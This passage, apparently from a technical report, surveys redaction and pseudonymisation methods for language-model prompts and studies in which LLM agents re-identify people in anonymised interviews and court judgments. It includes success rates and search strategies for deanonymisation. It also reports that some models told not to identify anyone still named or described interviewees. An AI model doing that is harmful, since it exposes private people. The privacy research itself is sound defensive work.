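### What survives

The next table compares what a reader can still recover under each method. "Link to world knowledge" means the reader can connect an item in the text with facts outside it, such as what stained-glass restorers handle at work.

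| Method | Who is who | Type | Order in time | Size of numbers | Link to world knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanking | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Type labels | Lost | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Numbered placeholders | Kept if the software links every mention | Kept | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Surrogates, chosen separately | Kept if the software links every mention | Kept | False | False | False |
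| Consistent date shifting (dates only) | Not applicable | Kept | Kept, with exact gaps | Not applicable | Seasons and public events may no longer match |
| Generalisation | Often lost | Kept | Kept if the time bands are narrower than the gap | Rough | Partly kept |
| Added noise (numbers and dates) | Not applicable | Kept | Kept if the gap is much larger than the noise | Approximate | Mostly kept |
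| Full rewriting | Depends on the instructions | Depends on the instructions | Depends on the instructions | Depends on the instructions | Depends on the instructions |

Two examples from Deußer and colleagues show what numbered placeholders lose. One is a school science question about when a solar eclipse occurs. The model answered the original correctly, but after the redactor replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location placeholders, it answered that an eclipse occurs when LOC-1's shadow falls on LOC-2. In the other example, the euro rises from $1.36 to $1.40. Placeholders replaced both prices, so nobody could tell which was larger, and the model concluded that the euro had fallen.

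A surrogate gives the model a false link to world knowledge, which can protect people better than giving it no link. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) asked a language model which of ten candidate names belonged to a marked person in published European court judgments. The model was right 99.5% of the time on the original text, 34% when "[PERSON]" replaced the names, and 11% when surrogates did, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers think the neutral label lets the model recall the real person from judgments in its training data, while a false name leads it away from that person.

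This protection is fragile, though, because both versions hide the same words. An attacker who knows that the names are false can replace them all with "[PERSON]" and recover the easier version.

Surrogates also help hide identifiers that the detector missed. A leftover "Tolley" is obvious among "[PERSON]" labels, but among surrogates it looks like one more invented name. This works only if the surrogates are convincing. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026) cites earlier research showing that poor ones can help an attacker tell real identifiers from fake ones.

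### Keeping surrogates consistent across documents

A patient's record may contain dozens of letters, and a researcher who wants to follow the patient through them needs the surrogates to match. Maier and colleagues measure three ways in which they can fail to:

- Collision: different people get the same surrogate.
- Fragmentation: one person gets several surrogates within a document.
- Drift: one person's surrogate changes from document to document.

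Their software strips titles, capitals and punctuation from each name, then computes a surrogate from the remaining spelling and a secret key. "Dr. Weber" and "weber" therefore get the same surrogate, but "Weber" and "Kay Weber" do not. In the referral letter, this method could turn "Marian Tolley" into "Joyce Amery" and "Mrs. Tolley" into "Mrs. Lund", so the letter would seem to be about two women. An unrelated "Mr. Tolley" in another letter in the archive would also become "Mr. Lund".

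In emails from the energy company Enron, the drift rate was 37.7% for people and 48.6% for organisations. The rate for people was 5.0% in German cardiology letters, but the researchers had inserted those names themselves, with fewer variants than occur in real correspondence. Matching names more aggressively would reduce drift but cause more collisions.

*Consistent Relexicalization of Clinical Documents using Graph-Based Approach* (Das, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) describes Oracle's attempt to solve this for medical records. It gives an example of the errors that arise when software replaces each detail separately. The software changes a patient's birth date from Tuesday, June 12, 1973 to Tuesday, June 18, 1980, which was actually a Wednesday. The note, dated September 2023, still mentions the patient's 50th birthday, although the new birth date makes the patient 43. The doctor, called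 both "Jon Smith" and "J Smith" in the original, becomes Morgan Blake in one place and B Cooper in another.

Oracle's system builds a graph of the people in a patient's record. It links two mentions if they share a record number, and otherwise compares names, gender and other details. For dates, it picks one offset per patient and checks the result against four rules:

- Events stay in the same order.
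- The gaps between them stay the same.
- Date formats stay the same, and weekdays match the new dates.
- Illnesses still occur at plausible ages and in plausible seasons.

The last two rules limit which offsets the software can use. Moving every date by 98 days, or 14 weeks, preserves weekdays but could put a winter flu case in autumn. Moving them by 364 days, or 52 weeks, preserves the weekday and the season. But if the software used only multiples of 364, an attacker would have few offsets to try.

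Das and colleagues tested the system on 400 documents, half of them real. It kept 97.8% of time gaps intact, compared with 11.8% for shifting dates at random, and gave 92.5% of mentions a consistent surrogate, compared with 62.1% for an earlier system that prompts a language model. But it kept events in order only 81.8% of the time. Adding the same number of days to every date cannot change their order, so the errors must have another source, perhaps dates that the software missed or records that it failed to link. The software can also choose a new offset when a later document fails the checks, which would shift that document's dates by a different amount from those in any documents already released.

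Consistent substitutes also weaken privacy. *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* (2019), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, distinguishes deterministic pseudonymisation, which always gives a person the same substitute, from fully randomised pseudonymisation, which gives a new one each time. A deterministic substitute lets a researcher follow Joyce Amery through ten years of letters, but it also lets an attacker who recognises her in one letter identify her in all the others.

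### Prϵϵmpt: encryption and noise

Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Prϵϵmpt*, describe a system that treats identifiers differently according to how the model uses them. If only the format matters, as with names and card numbers, the system encrypts the value. If the approximate size matters, as with ages and salaries, it adds noise. In their conference slides, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues work through a request for a retirement plan for Kaiser Soze, who is 50 and earns $500,000 a year:

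1. A named-entity model on the user's side labels the name, the age and the salary.
2. The software encrypts the name, which becomes Marcus Chen.
3. It adds noise to the numbers, so Marcus Chen is 48 and earns $485,000.
4. The remote model writes a plan for Marcus Chen.
5. The software decrypts the name in the plan, which now addresses Kaiser Soze. The age and salary stay at 48 and $485,000, because the software keeps no record of the noise.

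The encryption is format-preserving, meaning it uses a secret key to shuffle all the valid values of a format. A nine-digit Social Security number becomes another nine-digit number, and no two numbers become the same one, so anyone with the key can reverse the process. The user needs to store only a key of fixed size, whereas a key table grows with every identifier. Posada and colleagues use the same kind of encryption for record numbers in the Stanford notes they released.

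Preserving the format seems to help. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-4 look up facts in 31 short contexts. It answered all 31 questions correctly with format-preserving encryption, 24 with random values in the wrong format, and 22 with ordinary encryption, which produces random bytes.

Format-preserving encryption is less suitable for details with few possible values, such as ages, because small sets are easier to attack. NIST's draft revision of the US standard, *Methods for Format-Preserving Encryption* (2025), raises the minimum number of possible values for one approved method and drops the other.

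For the noise, Prϵϵmpt uses metric differential privacy, which makes nearby values hard to tell apart. Let $M(x)$ be the noisy version of a true value $x$. For any other possible value $x'$ and any output $y$, the noise must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(x)=y] \le e^{\epsilon |x-x'|}\,\Pr[M(x')=y]$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ means more noise and more privacy. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and an attacker knows that a patient is either 61 or 63, with equal probability. After seeing the noisy age, the attacker can guess right at most 55% of the time. If the choice is between 61 and 31, the limit rises to 95%, so the method hides a patient's exact age but not their generation.

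The paper also gives a theorem for the whole system, which bounds the attacker's advantage by $e^{l\epsilon}$ plus a negligible term, where $l$ is the largest difference between the hidden numbers. An advantage of 0 means random guessing and 1 means certainty, so the bound as printed guarantees nothing, because $e^{l\epsilon}$ is never below 1. The 55% and 95% limits follow from the definition of the noise and do not depend on the theorem.

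If a prompt gives someone's age twice and their birth year once, the software by default splits the privacy budget $\epsilon$ three ways and adds heavier noise to each number separately, so they contradict each other. If the user specifies that the numbers are linked, the software adds noise to the age once, copies the noisy age to the second mention and computes the birth year from it.

Dates in the referral letter would need the same treatment. The preprint *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) gives dates as an example of format-preserving encryption, which replaces one valid date with another. Encrypting Dr. Pryce's dates this way would scramble their order, and adding noise to each one separately could reverse it. If the user instead told the software that the test came fourteen days after the first dose, it could add noise to one date and compute the other from it, which amounts to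 consistent date shifting. *Prϵϵmpt* describes finding such links automatically, like the one between "Paris" and "France", as an open problem.

Prϵϵmpt is meant for what the paper calls invariant prompts, where the right answer doesn't depend on the hidden value, or at least not on small changes to it. Translation is the clearest case, because a sentence about Kaiser translates in the same way as one about Marcus. In an example from the conference poster by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, the question is whether Adam, who earns $80,000, earns more than Bob, who earns $60,000. The model is given Jane with $82,744 and Will with $58,634, it answers "Jane", and the software restores "Adam". If Bob earned $79,500, the noise added to the salaries could easily reverse the answer.

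The paper proves that invariant prompts lose nothing on average, but this is nearly true by definition. It is harder to know which prompts are invariant. Dr. Pryce's is not, because the answer depends on the dates and the job. Prϵϵmpt also protects only details that are sensitive by themselves, so it would leave "the cathedral's stained-glass restorer" in the letter, which would help with the diagnosis but compromise Marian Tolley's privacy.

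### The most that an ideal reader can learn

Information theory sets a limit on what any reader can get from redacted text. Let $X$ be the original text, $Z$ the redacted text and $Y$ the correct answer to some question. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ measures, in bits, how much reading $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. If the redactor works only from $X$, perhaps with a key or random numbers that have nothing to do with the answer, then

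$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X)$$

This is the data-processing inequality. Redaction can preserve information about the answer or destroy it, but cannot create it.

Suppose an archive contains letters about patients who started a drug and had a bad test result fourteen days apart. The drug came first in half of the letters and the test in the other half, and only the dates show which. Before seeing the dates, a reader has one bit of uncertainty about whether the drug came first in a given letter.

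| Treatment of the two dates | Information about the order | Best achievable accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 bit | 100% |
| Blanked | 0 bits | 50% |
| Both shifted by the same unknown number of days | 1 bit | 100% |
| Each shifted separately, by up to 30 days either way | About 0.2 bits | 70% |

How much information a method destroys depends on the question. If the question is how many days separate two dates, blanking them leaves even a perfect reader guessing, and so does reducing both to "2026", as Safe Harbor requires. Shifting both dates by the same number of days preserves the answer, because the difference between them doesn't change. But the shift would destroy much of the information needed to tell whether the test fell in a week when the laboratory's equipment was faulty, since that depends on the actual date.

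The archive is artificial because it has no other clues to the order of events. In the real letter, Dr. Pryce asks whether the drug could be the cause, which implies that the drug came first, so a reader could work out the order even with every date blanked. Text often gives the same information more than once, and in those cases redaction may remove less information than you would expect from the number of words removed.

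The inequality limits what an ideal reader, who makes perfect use of the text, can do. Such a reader can never do better with the redacted text than with the original, because they could redact the original themselves. A real model uses information imperfectly, so it can score higher when some of the text is gone. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, four of the five models that Deußer and colleagues tried scored higher on redacted questions. The researchers suspect that names trigger false associations the models memorised in training.

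Noise can help in a similar way. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-4o answer questions about financial reports. With the original figures, at least half of the answers were exactly right, but a quarter were off by more than twelve times the correct value. With mild noise, the typical answer was off by 2.4%, and a quarter were off by more than 0.87 times the correct value. The noise made typical answers slightly worse but apparently prevented some very large errors.

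Some gains are accidental. In one medical question that Deußer and colleagues quote, the redactor had replaced three of the four answer options with placeholders. The model chose A, the only option still legible, and was marked correct, although the reference answer was C.

### Searching for the least disclosure

In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2026) use trial and error to look for the smallest set of details that a model needs to answer a prompt. Their software can retain each identifier, abstract it ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or redact it, which here means replacing it with a placeholder.

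The search begins by testing each identifier alone. If both abstracting and redacting it spoil the answer, the software keeps it. The software then redacts or abstracts everything else as far as those tests allow and checks the answer again. If the answer fails, the software tries more revealing versions of the prompt, each relaxing one identifier by one step. A small model trained to compare prompts for privacy determines which version to try next, and the search stops at the first one that passes. For open-ended requests, a version passes if GPT-4o judges its answer, with the original details restored, to be as good as the answer to the original prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the model must answer correctly five times out of five.

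In one example, a user wants an itinerary for Munnar and Tekkady in Kerala and has already booked flights from Hyderabad to Kochi. The final version keeps "Tekkady" and the two travel dates, describes Munnar as a popular hill station in South India, describes Hyderabad and Kochi just as vaguely, and replaces Kerala with a placeholder. The search can be long, because $n$ identifiers with three options each allow up to $3^n$ versions. The nine identifying details in the referral letter allow up to 19,683.

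Larger models mostly needed less identifying detail. On real user requests, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the identifiers, needed a vaguer version of 8.6% and needed the originals of only 5.7%. The smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B, needed the originals of 69.7%. On multiple-choice questions in medicine and law, GPT-4.1 could do without 98%. The 98% probably overstates how much can be redacted, because the test used only questions that every model could already answer correctly five times in a row, and some models may have seen the questions in training. Redacting everything still often spoiled the answer, so the few details the models needed did matter.

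The search doesn't always find the true minimum. The small model that compares prompts for privacy matched human judgements only 71% of the time, rising to 89% where people largely agreed with each other. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to choose the redactions without a search, some of their choices were more private than the search's result and still led to a good answer.

More basically, a user can't run this search to protect a live prompt. For an open-ended request, the software has to compare each answer with the model's answer to the original text, so the provider has already received everything the user wanted to hide. Zhou and colleagues treat the results as a benchmark and as training data for a small local model that could eventually make the choice before anything leaves the user's device.

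### Why users struggle to predict the loss

Without such a tool, a user has to guess how much a redaction will hurt performance. Deußer and colleagues found no significant correlation between the drop in a model's score and either the number of identifiers in the text or its length. Language models also predict this poorly. When Zhou and colleagues had nine of them choose the redactions, the models tended to abstract details that they could have removed altogether, and mostly disclosed more than the search had shown to be necessary.

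Prediction is even harder when the software adds noise to words. *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions* (Carpentier, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studies a method that represents each word as a point in space, with words of similar meaning close together. The software moves the point in a random direction and replaces the word with one near the new position. In the paper's sample text, a moderate setting turned Emily Carter, born on April 12, 1990, into someone named Rachel, born on April 13. The result was ungrammatical but still recognisably about a person. A stronger setting produced gibberish, some of it in other alphabets.

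The same setting can ruin one prompt and barely affect another, and small software details also matter. Carpentier and colleagues used an exact search for the nearest word when they reran experiments from an influential earlier paper. In most of these experiments, the method returned the original word 99% of the time, so it protected almost nothing. The team suspects that the earlier researchers used a faster, approximate search without mentioning it.

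One proposed remedy is to have a small local model summarise both the original and the altered text, then use the similarity of the summaries to predict how well the large model will do on the altered text. For summarisation, this avoided wasting up to 12% of prompts. Resending the prompt with a little less noise each time until the answer is good enough is risky, because a provider that receives many noisy versions can average out the noise and recover the original.

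## Identifying people from the text that remains

Readers can still infer a lot about the people in a document after every direct identifier has been removed. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, had GPT-4.1 redact 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. It removed all the direct identifiers that annotators had marked and 99% of the indirect ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then tried to infer details such as age, nationality and occupation for each person mentioned in the redacted judgments, and recovered about a third of them. When the redactor was a trained classifier that masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers, Claude recovered two-thirds.

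To identify someone from inferred details, an attacker needs a combination of details that fits only one person, and then a way to find out who that person is. Inferring that someone is a Turkish man in his forties is not enough, because millions of people fit that description.

### How indirect details combine

Gender, postal code and date of birth can be enough to identify someone. In a postal area with 8,000 residents, half of them women, the chance that another woman shares a given woman's date of birth is only about 13%, because 80 years contain about 29,000 possible dates. The three details together should therefore single out most people. Oh and colleagues cite published estimates that they single out between 63% and 87% of the US population.

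Safe Harbor removes full birth dates and small postal areas, but free text contains many identifying details that no list of identifiers covers. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, give the examples of a patient who lives on the fourteenth floor of a council block with a broken lift and one who left prison on a particular date. The stained-glass restorer's job in the referral letter is the same kind of detail.

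Identifying such a patient used to take hours of searching, so few people would have bothered. Language models that can search the web have made it cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) spent $1 to $4 per person on work that they say could take a human investigator hours.

### A test with known answers

The success rate of such attacks is hard to measure because nobody can check the answers when the text is truly anonymous. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, got around this by creating synthetic interviews with people whose identities they already knew. They started with 822 people who had answered questions on Reddit's r/IAmA forum and had linked to web pages about themselves. A model extracted facts from those pages and wrote an interview with each person about using AI at work. About half of the facts appeared in the interviews,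 some only by implication. Reviewers removed people's names and other details, such as the name of a company the speaker had founded. When 30 people tried to tell some of these interviews from real ones, they were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each a model plus settings such as how much it reasons and whether it can search. They told each one to identify the interviewee and blocked search results from r/IAmA. The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Two of those five used models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, so no provider could notice or stop the attack.

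Web search helped every model that Wen and Li tested both with and without it, but Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees with search turned off, using what they had learned in training. Even with search on, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash often searched for the right name before it had appeared in any result. In about 80% of those cases, they also produced the name with search turned off, so they had mostly been using the web to confirm a guess.

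For models that did rely on search, the main difficulty was finding a page that named the right person. Even the best configuration did so for only 53% of the interviews. Once the name had appeared, the models identified the person 91% of the time.

Wrong answers offer people limited protection, because the models' confidence ratings are a good guide to which answers are correct. Among the six strongest configurations with search, only 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked as high confidence. An attacker can therefore process a large archive and look only at the high-confidence answers, although for some models this discards most of the correct ones too.

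The risk also varied a lot by occupation. Counting only confident answers, the average configuration identified about half of the professors and 6% of the actors. A professor's university, field and publications are all online and together identify one person, while an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast.

### What the 85% figure measures

Wen and Li next ran Presidio on 143 of the interviews to mask any remaining names, places and similar items. At least one of 12 attackers still identified the interviewee in 85.3% of those interviews.

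The 85% figure covers only the 143 interviews that at least one of the 12 attackers had already identified, so it is not the rate at which masking fails across all documents. Masking protected 21 of those 143 people. In the full set, 316 of the 822 interviews had not been identified by any attacker even before masking.

The sample was also skewed towards interviews that were easy to identify. Before masking, the best attackers identified 97% of the sample, but only about 78% of all the interviews that anyone could identify. "At least one of 12" is also a demanding standard for a defence. The average attacker's success rate fell from 75% to 62% after masking.

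Still, that drop is small for a method many organisations treat as standard practice. Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters because reviewers had already removed the obvious identifiers. Most of the identifying information was in ordinary wording, such as a job description next to a project and the years it took.

### Real interviews and why the rates differ

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had conducted with professionals, 125 of them scientists, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 scientists who had mentioned a publication and matched six of them to specific published work. Some matches were theses, which have a single author, while others had several authors and so only narrowed the interviewee down to a small group. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than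 50 cents.

Lermen and colleagues had an agent try to identify 33 scientists from interviews about their past research. The agent proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and accepted nine, rejecting the other two because the interview contradicted the academic profile of the person named.

Wen and Li ran their model on all 1,250 interviews. On the first pass, it gave a confident answer for 124, but in 60 of these it had only found Anthropic's dataset online. They generally accepted a match only if the model named the same person in at least three of four runs, which left 43. Some of the 43 may still be wrong, since a model can repeat a mistake, and the rule probably also excluded some correct matches.

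| Test | Identified | Share | Who was in the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, Hacker News | 226 of 338 | 67% | Forum users who had linked their own LinkedIn profile |
| Wen and Li, synthetic interviews | Best model | 48% | People with web pages about themselves |
| Lermen and colleagues, real interviews | 9 of 33 | 27% | Scientists who discussed past research |
| Li, real interviews | 6 of 24 | 25% | Scientists who mentioned a publication |
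| Wen and Li, real interviews | 43 of 1,250 | 3.4% | Everyone Anthropic published |

Most of the spread comes from the last column. Out of all 125 scientists, Li matched six (4.8%), and Lermen and colleagues found nine (7.2%). Scientists are easy to identify because the interviewer asked them to describe a recent project, and projects often end in a paper that anyone can find. The other 1,125 people were creative professionals and members of the general workforce, and many of them presumably have no public work to match.

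The people in the synthetic interviews are even easier to identify. More than half of the 822 are journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors, and a model wrote their interviews from pages that an attacker could find. Real interviewees say many things that appear nowhere online. Wen and Li warn against treating their figures as an estimate for the general population. The test is more useful for comparing models and defences.

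The Hacker News result likely also overstates how easily ordinary users can be identified. Lermen and colleagues took users of this technology forum who had openly linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent to work out who they were. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, so 90% of its answers were right. The researchers acknowledge that people who link their real names are easier to find than people who hide them, but argue that wrong guesses should be no more common on ordinary profiles. Even if so, a smaller share of the agent's answers would be right, because it would identify fewer people correctly. For example, if it still named 25 wrong people out of 338 but only 17 right ones, 40% of its answers would be correct.

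How many people can be identified also depends on what they write about. In a larger experiment, Lermen and colleagues tried to match Hacker News accounts to a pool of LinkedIn profiles. They found 45% of the pairs, and 99% of the matches they made were correct. An older method, adapted from an attack on Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. But when they tried to link the accounts of people who had posted in different Reddit film communities, the new method found only 2.8% of the pairs, again with 99% of matches correct.

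Li told Anthropic about the matches within a day of the release and asked it to take the interviews down. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to publication of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard", and clarified the dataset's description. Li points out that the script for the general workforce interviews included a promise that nothing would be "personally attributed to you". Consent to publication answers part of the complaint, but participants who read that promise could reasonably have expected anonymity.

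### When the attacker already knows something

The attackers so far had only the text and the public web to work from. A colleague, neighbour or former partner already knows a few facts about the person and wants to learn the rest. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions about invented patients, and WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT.

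Each record is split into atomic claims (single facts such as "she goes to a weekly book club"). The attacker receives reworded versions of three of these claims and searches the sanitised collection for the record that fits them best. A language model then compares that record with the original, claim by claim, and scores how much of the original information remains.

After Microsoft's Azure tool removed personal identifiers from the exam questions, the score was 74%. This isn't the share of patients identified, and quoting it as a failure rate would be misleading. Untouched text scored only 85%, because the search sometimes finds the wrong record and the scoring is imperfect. Much of the 74% also comes from symptoms and test results, which a medical redactor is supposed to keep.

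Given three random facts about a person, the attacker found the right record 79% of the time after the Azure tool had sanitised the text, and 92% of the time without sanitisation. For the chat conversations, the figures were 82% and 97%. So the tool did little to stop someone who knows a few ordinary facts about a person from finding that person's record and reading everything else in it. However, the test assumes that the person is in the collection, which a real attacker may not know.

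Stronger methods reduce accuracy more. An anonymiser that repeatedly rewrites the text cut the rate for exam questions to 54%, but a model's accuracy in answering them fell from 69% to 62%. Xin and colleagues also tried generating entirely new records under differential privacy, which limits how much any one original record can influence the output. The information score fell to about 10% or less, but accuracy fell to about 42%, slightly below the model's 44% with no patient notes.

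### How often this happens to patients

Documented attempts to identify people from de-identified health records are very rare, and successful ones are rarer still. Ford and colleagues cite a review that found six published attacks on health data, none of which involved clinical text. Only one of these attacks was on data that met a recognised de-identification standard, and it identified about one person in 7,700. Ford and colleagues also know of no patient who has been identified from shared UK research data or from MIMIC-III, a widely used collection of American intensive-care records.

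This is less reassuring than it sounds, because somebody who recognises a neighbour in a dataset has no reason to say so publicly, and the neighbour may never find out. Ford and colleagues also wrote before the studies of web-searching agents described above. None of those studies used clinical notes, so we don't know how well the agents would identify patients from a hospital archive. Most patients should be harder to identify than scientists, because there is less online about their illnesses than about a scientist's research project, but a patient with an unusual public job could be an exception.

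Ford and colleagues conclude that the risk is "very low" when hospitals keep the text in a secure data environment. There, approved researchers work on the custodian's own computers and cannot bring in other data to match against it. The paper multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{identified}) = P(\text{identifier missed}) \times P(\text{attacker recognises it}) \times P(\text{attacker gets access})$$

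The first is 1% to 3% per identifier for the best detectors, though the misses add up over a whole document. The second is close to zero if the software has hidden the missed names among convincing surrogates, and the third is close to zero if the environment works as designed.

The calculation leaves out patients whom a reader could recognise from indirect details alone, although the paper discusses them elsewhere. Almost all of their protection comes from controlling access. The conclusion therefore doesn't apply to text that a hospital sends to a cloud model or publishes, unless a contract, a court's protective order or something similar restricts what the recipient can do. The authors also have some stake in the answer, since both organisations that the paper presents as examples of good practice employ some of them.

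### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

One defence is to attack the text yourself and rewrite whatever gives the person away. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM ANONYMIZATION AGAINST AGENTIC RE-IDENTIFICATION*, built a system called AURA that does this in stages:

1. A model with web search reads the original and lists the kinds of detail that could identify this particular person.
2. A second model without web search tries to infer those details, and the software rewrites the text until it no longer can.
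3. The software compares the rewrite with the original to see which passages changed, then generates several new versions of only those passages.
4. It scores each version for privacy and for lost information, and picks the most private one that is not too specific.

Li and colleagues tested AURA on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews. Their count is higher than 43 because they also accepted a match to a small group, such as one paper's co-authors. They used three models to try to identify the interviewees from each version. To measure what information remained, they checked whether a reader could still connect facts about an interviewee's background with what that person had said about AI.

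| Method | Identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Earlier anonymiser with a simulated attacker | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

AURA is clearly better than the earlier anonymiser on both counts. But it loses about a quarter of the information, and human raters judged 13% of the rewrites they assessed to be unfaithful to the original. It comes with no guarantee against stronger attackers, and the best of the three attackers tested still identified six or seven people. The detailed instructions did worse than the brief ones, probably because they told the model more about what to preserve.

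AURA, like the search for the least disclosure, is awkward to use on live prompts because its first stage needs the complete original text. Even if the hospital runs the model for that stage itself, the web queries could reveal what the text contains. AURA is therefore better suited to preparing records for release than to hiding a prompt from a provider.

A cheaper approach is to learn from past attacks which words to remove. Wen and Li trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a model small enough to run locally, on records of what the attackers had searched for. Redacting the passages it chose removed 2.6% of the text and cut the average attacker's success rate from 75% to 35%, while Presidio cut it to 62%. Wen and Li have not yet tested the model on other kinds of text or against new attackers.

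Most rewriting systems also focus on protecting one person. Oh and colleagues used the earlier anonymiser, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the rewriting model, to protect the applicant in the court judgments. It protected 47% of the applicant's details but only 36% of the details of everyone in the document. Relatives mentioned in a medical record, or colleagues mentioned in a complaint, may have as much to lose as the patient or the complainant.

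### Generalising until several people fit

Another defence is to make details vaguer until they fit several people. Grötzner and Tippe, in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, set the minimum at five, and their software looks for combinations of details that fit fewer. It drops details the request doesn't need, replaces names with invented ones, generalises what is left, and redacts only as a last resort. In a request from a student, "TU Berlin" became "a German technical university" and an exact grade became "a very good final grade".

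On 127 test prompts, the software removed all the personal identifiers that stood alone, while Presidio removed 53%. It also hid 90% of the business secrets that a reader would have to infer from context, compared with Presidio's 3%. On 27 deliberately difficult prompts, the software's success rate for personal data fell to 82%. The failures were all long requests for career advice, where the advice depended on the unusual combination of details.

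The "five people" are an estimate by a language model, which guesses from memory how many people fit a description, without searching the web. In one of the failed cases, the human reviewers could not agree whether the description fitted one person or more than five. Web search improved every attacker that Wen and Li tested with and without it, so a model that can't search will probably sometimes classify a person as safe from identification when they aren't.

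Generalising ruined the answer to 18% of the prompts, slightly better than Presidio's 22%. It did worst on technical questions. One user asked about an error code in a program called PhotoMaster Pro X, and generalising changed the program's name but kept the code. The code is specific to that program, so the model could give only generic advice.

The method is also slow, adding 14 seconds to a typical prompt, compared with 0.03 seconds for Presidio. The small local models that Grötzner and Tippe tried in 2025 could not carry it out, so they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a stand-in for a local model. Newer small models may be capable enough. Until an organisation has one that is, it would have to send the original text to the kind of company from which it wants to keep the text.

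### Telling the model not to identify people

Wen and Li also left the interviews unchanged and added an instruction not to identify anyone. This cut the average success rate to 22%, a larger drop than any change to the text produced. But models varied widely in how often they followed the instruction. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting never named anyone, while Llama 4 Maverick named somebody in 139 of 143 interviews.

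When a model withheld a person's name, it had already found that name in its search results 37% of the time. In 58% of these refusals, it still described the person, sometimes in enough detail for a reader to look them up. An attacker can leave the instruction out, so the instruction is more useful for preventing a well-meaning user's model from identifying someone by accident.

### False details and confident mistakes

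The last defence replaces true details with false ones. When Wen and Li did this to the interviews, changing less than 1% of the characters, the attackers' average success rate fell from 75% to 34%. In 44 of the 143 interviews, no attacker found the right person. In others, the models noticed that a detail contradicted the rest, attributed it to a transcription error, and named the right person anyway.

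In *Sanitization or Deception?*, Paudel, Mandal and colleagues argue that a lower attack success rate is not enough to show that a method protects privacy. An attacker who is confident in a wrong guess has been deceived. In one example, a new parent's post about a "first baby child" becomes a post about having a child during exams. A reader would no longer guess the parent's real age, but would confidently guess that the parent is a student.

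To tell the two apart, Paudel and colleagues measure accuracy and confidence separately, in bits:

$$\text{leakage} = H + \log_2(\text{accuracy}) \qquad \text{confidence boost} = H + \log_2(\text{average confidence})$$

Here $H$ is the attacker's uncertainty before reading the text. If there are four equally likely age groups, $H$ is 2 bits. If the attacker is right 25% of the time after sanitisation and reports 25% confidence, leakage and confidence boost are both zero, and the attacker has learned nothing from the text. If the attacker is just as accurate but reports 80% confidence, leakage is still zero, but the confidence boost is 1.7 bits, which indicates deception.

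Paudel and colleagues tested three models on invented Reddit-style conversations. Telling the models to hide personal details reduced the attacker's accuracy, and telling them to mislead reduced it more. Models asked only to hide details still sometimes produced deceptive text. The confidence figures are the attacking model's own estimates, so they are a rough guide.

Grötzner and Tippe see false details as an advantage, because an intruder who knows that some are invented has to check all of them. The disagreement is partly about who is harmed by a mistake. An advertiser who gets someone's age wrong does little harm, but an employer who confidently links a damaging interview to the wrong person could seriously harm that person. Wen and Li found that this kind of error is common even without false details. When the right person was in the search results but the model chose another answer,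 it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

False details can also mislead the reader the text is meant to help. If Marian Tolley's real job could expose her to lead but the text says she makes theatre costumes, a kidney specialist reading it has no reason to ask about lead.

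## How redacted prompts change model answers

Redacting a prompt can leave a model's accuracy unchanged or cut it by more than half, depending mostly on whether the answer depends on the removed information. Removing the director's name from a film review doesn't change whether the review is favourable. But if the redactor replaces every name with "NAME" in a puzzle about seven friends swapping books, nobody can work out who ended up with which book.

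### Five models on eleven benchmarks

In September 2026, Deußer and colleagues published one of the broadest tests of how redaction changes model answers, using 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks. A small language model replaced names, places, products, amounts of money and similar details with numbered placeholders, both in the questions and in any worked examples that came with them. Five models answered both the original and the redacted versions. Software put the original values back into the answers before scoring them, so "LOC-2" counted as correct if it stood for the right place.

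The table gives scores before and after redaction for the two strongest models and the range of changes for all five. The other three are Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-27B and Teuken-7B.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B | Change across all five, in points |
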